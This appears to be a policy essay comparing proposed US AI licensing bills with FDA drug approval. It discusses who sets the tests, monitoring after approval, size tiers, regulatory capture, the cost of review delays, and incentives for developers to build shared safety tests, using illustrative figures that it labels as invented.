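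The bills differ on who chooses the tests. Under FRONTIER, testing organisations propose their own methods, while under the SAFE AI Act the government sets the standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for binding standards set by the government, not by AI companies. Andrew Freedman, who runs the pro-verification group Fathom, thinks a law that tries to fix perfect rules will fail because the technology changes too fast. He would rather have a "competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world results (quoted in Capitol Releases). A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting the pass mark and letting testers compete on methods.

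### Risks that a release decision misses

A model may become dangerous after approval. Users find new ways around its safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, and the developer gives it new abilities.

Drug regulators face a similar problem. The painkiller Vioxx had been on sale for about five years when Merck withdrew it, and in 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to order studies of drugs already on sale. So this objection is a good reason to keep monitoring a model after approval, but a weaker reason to let companies release it without approval.

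The July FRONTIER text partly deals with later changes to a model by requiring a new risk assessment for any "substantial modification", such as publishing the model's weights or adding an important new feature. Officials would have to decide which changes count. Counting every update might lead developers to delay security fixes to avoid the paperwork, while counting very few could let a company win approval for a weak version and add the dangerous abilities later.

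Some harms happen before a model is submitted for approval, as in the Hugging Face incident. The MONITOR Act would require approval only before release, which is too late to prevent these harms. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before companies use them internally, much as the FDA can stop a drug company from starting its first trial in people. The drawback is that officials would be involved in companies' research as well as their sales.

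### Small firms and new ones

Licensing can protect established developers from competition because a fixed cost burdens a small company more than a large one. The July FRONTIER text limits this effect by sorting developers into tiers by size. Its middle tier covers a developer that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The top tier, which verification organisations would assess, starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

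Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $5 million a year. A company at the bottom of the middle tier, which starts at $1 billion of AI spending over three years, spends about $333 million a year, so compliance would add 1.5 percent. For a company at the bottom of the top tier, the same $5 million would add 0.15 percent, though its stricter duties would cost more. Neither increase is likely to drive a developer out of business, and a start-up or university laboratory would fall below both tiers.

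The thresholds could miss dangerous models. A developer enters the middle tier only if it meets both criteria, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale would stay out however much it spent. The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less money and computing power, the law will cover a shrinking share of the dangerous ones.

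A strict approval law could be much harder on developers who publish their models' weights. They cannot promise a regulator that they will monitor users or switch the model off, so they would need stronger evidence of safety before release. That is reasonable for the most dangerous models, but it would favour the largest American developers, which mostly keep their weights secret.

### Capture

An industry captures its regulator when the regulator starts to serve the companies instead of the public. Licensing gives established firms more reason to seek capture, because they can gain from rules that keep newcomers out. The Trump administration expressed the same worry when it accused the AI companies of "moat-digging."

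Funding is another way for companies to influence a regulator. Fees from drug companies pay for well over half of the FDA's work on human drugs. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends mandatory fees for AI developers, because a regulator needs money to hire people who understand the technology. Mandatory fees on terms set by law carry less risk of influence than fees a company can withhold when it dislikes a decision.

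Private testers are more exposed. Only a handful of developers would fall into FRONTIER's top tier, so a single one could provide much of a testing organisation's income if developers paid for their own assessments. The organisation would know that a harsh report might send that client to a competitor. FRONTIER sets conflict-of-interest rules for the organisations, allows their licences to be revoked, and requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on their independence. The risk of losing a licence works slowly as a deterrent, though, because someone must first discover that a model the organisation verified was too risky.

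The regulator could also serve the politicians in charge of it. All three congressional proposals would put it in the Commerce Department, whose secretary reports to the President and has already reshaped the US institute. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, points out that the July text creates the office in a single line of the definitions. The commerce secretary would appoint its head, who would have to write most of the detailed rules.

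### Delay and its value

At the invented figure of $20 million a week used earlier, a 30-day review would cost an AI developer about $86 million. A review as long as the FDA's 10-month target would cost about $860 million, and the model would be out of date before it went on sale. No serious proposal copies the FDA's timetable, but reviews can lengthen when a regulator has too few experts.

Slow approval also hurts the public when the product is useful. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had sharply reduced the number of new medicines and left patients worse off overall. But delay can prevent harm. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking its American distributor for more safety data in 1960 and 1961, and the evidence of harm emerged before the drug could go on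 sale in the United States.

Kelsey's delay helped because other countries were already using the drug. An AI regulator would learn less by waiting if nobody was using the model in the meantime. A limited release to selected customers would let the regulator observe the model in use, and would cost the developer less than a complete ban.

Delay also gives companies a reason to cooperate. If approval took a day and cost nothing, a developer would gain little from a test that made approval faster. The regulator needs a wait long enough to matter to companies and a credible way to shorten it.

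### Who would see the information?

Licensing would almost certainly produce more safety evidence, because a company that needs permission cannot leave awkward questions unanswered. But most of this evidence would go to the regulator, not to rival companies. The FDA keeps much of what is in drug applications confidential, and under the July FRONTIER text, officials must protect trade secrets in the assessment reports.

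A testing organisation that assessed several developers could learn from each of them and improve its methods. The July text would also require the Commerce Department to find those methods adequate before licensing the organisation. This step is a little like the FDA's qualification of a biomarker, but the approval would apply only to that organisation. A competing organisation would have to submit its own plan, even to use the same test. The first organisation might prefer this arrangement, because having a better test could win it clients.

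### Would approval alone bring rivals together?

The FDA's history suggests that licensing would not supply the missing leverage, since the agency had power over new drugs for decades before companies pooled their kidney tests. The details of an approval law would matter, as the joining condition shows. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each week of faster review is worth $20 million to a developer and that joining a group to build a shared test costs it $10 million.

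| What the law offers | Time saved by the developer's own test | Time saved by a shared test | Extra value of the shared test (V) | Rise in chance of acceptance from joining (Δp) | Expected gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, with no procedure for accepting shared tests | None | 5 weeks | $100 million | 5 points | $5 million | Stays out |
| Approval and such a procedure, but the developer's own test does nearly as well | 4 weeks | 5 weeks | $20 million | 40 points | $8 million | Stays out |
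| Approval and such a procedure, with a larger reward for shared tests | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | $60 million | 40 points | $24 million | Joins |

The middle row resembles what happened with the FDA's later biomarkers, when the single-drug route made the shared route less attractive. An AI regulator that readily accepted each developer's own tests would have the same problem, however strict it was about releases.

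Officials could justify a larger reward for shared tests on safety grounds. If several competitors have tried a test on their own models, a regulator has less reason to suspect that one of them designed it to be easy and can compare the results directly. The regulator could then spend less time checking the method and shorten the developer's review by some of the time saved.

The free-rider problem would remain, because developers that contributed no data could also use the accepted test. Congress has addressed a similar problem in drug policy with a transferable reward. Since 2007, a company that wins approval for a treatment for certain neglected tropical diseases has received a voucher, which it can use or sell, for a faster FDA review of another drug. One voucher sold for $350 million in 2015. An AI law could likewise give a faster review to developers that had contributed data to an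 accepted test. If the reward were one extra week, worth $20 million, and the test had a 60 percent chance of acceptance, the expected reward would be 0.6 × $20 million = $12 million for each contributor. That exceeds the $10 million cost of contributing, even for a developer whose data made no difference to whether the test was accepted.

Critics doubt that vouchers have led to many treatments that companies would not have developed anyway. For AI, a faster review might also mean less scrutiny of a dangerous model. A regulator could limit the reward to models that scored well on the shared test, or review contributors' models first without shortening the review itself.

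If every developer relies on a shared test, a flaw in it could also let several dangerous models through at once, whereas different tests would probably miss different things. Officials could reduce this risk by adding unannounced tests of their own. The US institute would be well placed to do this, and under the SAFE AI Act its evaluators would already be inside the companies.

In July Schiff and the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would let AI developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). One of its main targets is distillation attacks, in which a foreign competitor trains its own model on an American model's answers. The act could make some cooperation safer for the companies,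 but it would not make a regulator accept what they produced. The MONITOR Act would create a decision that companies care about, but neither bill seems to link that decision to cooperation between companies. Hashim and colleagues mention no reward for joint evidence in any of the three congressional proposals.

The July FRONTIER text would need a fairly small change. It already has the Commerce Department judge testing methods, set minimum requirements for assessments and call on panels of experts. Congress could let a group of developers submit a test on its own, and require the department to answer by a fixed date and publish its decision so that any testing organisation could use the test.

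The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay could help with this. The drug companies got their answer on the kidney tests 25 months after announcing their consortium, and they started with working tests. AI developers are further behind. If the law made clear from the day it passed that officials would consider jointly built tests, developers could use the delay to build the first ones.
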